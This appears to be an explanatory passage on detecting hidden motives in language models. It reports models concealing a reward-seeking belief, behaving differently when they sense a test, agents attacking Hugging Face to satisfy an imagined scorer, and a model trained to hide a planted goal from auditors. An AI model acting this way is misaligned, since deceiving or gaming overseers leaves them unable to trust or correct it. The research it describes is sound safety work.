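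The gap is also a difference between two parties' effects, so the results would look the same if the grader's preference had come to matter more or if the other three had all come to matter less. Either change would make the model side with the grader, but the two might need different remedies. The trend also comes from a single training run.

A researcher with access to a model's internals can also change a belief without retraining. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activations in words and another to turn the words back into activations (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never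 mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one.

The description of Claude's activations included a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations at one point in the prompt. Odd answers became more common, and a random change to the activations had a smaller effect. This is good evidence that a belief about reward influenced the answer and that the answer did not disclose it. But Claude may have read the formula as a sign of what the operator wanted. Because the operator's and grader's preferences didn't conflict, the researchers can't tell from this experiment which of them Claude was serving.

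### When a model recognises a test

A model's belief that someone is testing it is a possible hidden influence, and it also threatens the methods for finding other influences. Suppose a lending model favours one religion by 10 percentage points in real applications, but treats religions equally whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's applications as tests, the audit will find a gap of only 2 points. Changing the religion at random does not help, because every application in the audit belongs to a test. In the notation of potential outcomes, the audit estimates

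E[Y(1, test) − Y(0, test)]

while the bank's customers experience

E[Y(1, real) − Y(0, real)]

Experiments show that a model's sense of being tested can change its behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) varied this sense by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, and found effects on decisions about harmful requests. The effect can make a model look more or less safe, since it may refuse because it detects a safety test or comply because it takes the task to be hypothetical.

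Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this research, Claude then misbehaved more and was less likely to mention being tested. This suggests that recognising the test had improved its behaviour, but a feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice genuine manipulation, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour in real use too.

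Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training a model to behave differently in tests, so that they know the right answer in advance. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that learned to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in real use. Steering the model against recognizing tests made it behave in tests as it would in real use. A habit deliberately tied to tests may be easier to switch off than one that arose in ordinary training.

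Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable way to measure the problem, because a model can act on that belief without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review from June 2026, puts the rate of such mentions at 10% to 15% in behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% to 3% in earlier models. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams worked with models trained to use type hints in tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no remark about being tested, and a 7.0% difference between tests and real use remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65.3%.

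To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its activations at 50 random points in each response. The descriptions indicated that it recognized a test in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test. In one transcript, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not, and it never raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

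Nobody can check such a description against what the model believed, so the researchers instead made tests more realistic and steered the model towards or away from recognizing them. The measure generally moved as they expected. This supports using it to compare evaluations, but not relying on the percentages themselves, because the descriptions often contain invented details. The results also show that the model recognized tests without showing whether this changed its behavior. If Claude would have left the engineer alone anyway, its suspicion did not influence that decision.

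The strength of a model's internal signal that it is being tested may not indicate how much that belief affects it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed the open Olmo models through the stages of training. The signal existed before any fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed level, but the effects of steering grew at every stage.

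An outsider sees even less, because companies often publish only a summary of a model's reasoning. In an experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries contained clear signs that the model recognized it was being tested.

"Being tested" can also cover several beliefs, much as a late hearing combines hunger, tiredness and earlier refusals. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two thoughts that the open model Qwen3-32B expressed about possibly harmful requests. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. An auditor who suppresses both thoughts together may see little overall change in compliance, even if each thought affects it.

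An auditor without access to a model's internals can at least make the cases harder to recognise as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Past applications from the bank's files should therefore work better than an invented application from a janitor with a six-figure income, even a carefully written one.

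### Reading motives from an incident

After a real incident, investigators usually have to start with the records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

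METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. The sequence of events supports this reading over another possible motive, stealing the benchmark's answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, and days before the attack, agents had worked out a general way to produce the required answers, so the answers alone would have gained them little. They still lacked a way to convince the scorer that they had reached those answers legitimately, and they believed it would read their transcripts to check.

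As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents' belief about the scorer was false, so the scorer's real rules cannot explain why they tried to satisfy it as they did. An investigator who had only those rules and a list of the agents' actions would have found much of their behaviour pointless.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the records. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some communication is missing, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small errors about what an agent had done. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts also had a reason to make themselves look innocent. But many of them discussed cheating at length anyway, so they probably didn't stage most of this reasoning.

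The transcripts also cover only a selected group, the agents that used the shared message board. Many of those that began looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, which is close to a natural experiment. METR's account of the motive would be more credible if agents with impossible tasks joined the attack much more often than agents with solvable ones, but that comparison would need records of the agents that never found the board.

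Even complete records would not show whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had known nobody would check their transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries to cover how agents would have behaved in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

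Rerunning a case can answer the first of these questions on a small scale. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a post from March 2026, investigates why Kimi K2.5 sometimes reported wrongdoing after reading a legal file about surveillance. Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane reduced the reporting rate from 65% to zero. This confirms that the surveillance material prompted the reports, but not whether Kimi aimed to protect the people under surveillance or to do what it thought a tester would approve of.

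### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can test how well auditors identify a goal by planting one and having them look for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue whatever it believed a *reward model* would score highly. A reward model is a program that stands in for human judgement during training.

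The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, and the team without access to its weights or training data did not find the goal.

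An outsider could notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but many goals would fit that observation, and so would training data that simply favored chocolate. To identify the planted goal, an auditor has to connect the chocolate with the missing medical advice and dozens of other oddities, and show that the model treats them all as ways to get a high score.

Asking the model helps little once it has learned to conceal the answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same goal in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it to resist interrogation. An automated questioner then got almost no confessions, even when it had been told the goal. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also failed, as did having it complete a sentence about why an assistant was behaving strangely. With the original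 model, these two indirect methods had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively.

Examining the model's internals was more promising. One feature became active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read about the Oxford study. But the same feature also responded to chemistry, and Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They are unsure whether the feature would have led a team without that knowledge to the goal.

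Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the search to AI agents that did not know the answer. According to the researchers, earlier success at this task had depended on access to the training data. Their agents sometimes found the goal without it, by questioning the model and reading descriptions of its activations. A typical successful agent prompted the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description that attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The descriptions mainly helped the agents recognise what the model's odd behaviours had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

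Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access expected the fault to lie in the later stages of training and mostly searched there, while those with only the early documents found the Oxford study almost at once. Inside the model, descriptions taken from a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models, so an auditor who had read only that layer would have found the behaviours but missed the goal.

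These audits may also be easier than a search for a goal that nobody planted. The invented documents gave the model an English account of its own behaviour, which the descriptions could repeat. A model might have no such account of a goal that emerged during ordinary training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are uncertain whether their method would detect something that a model cannot put into words.
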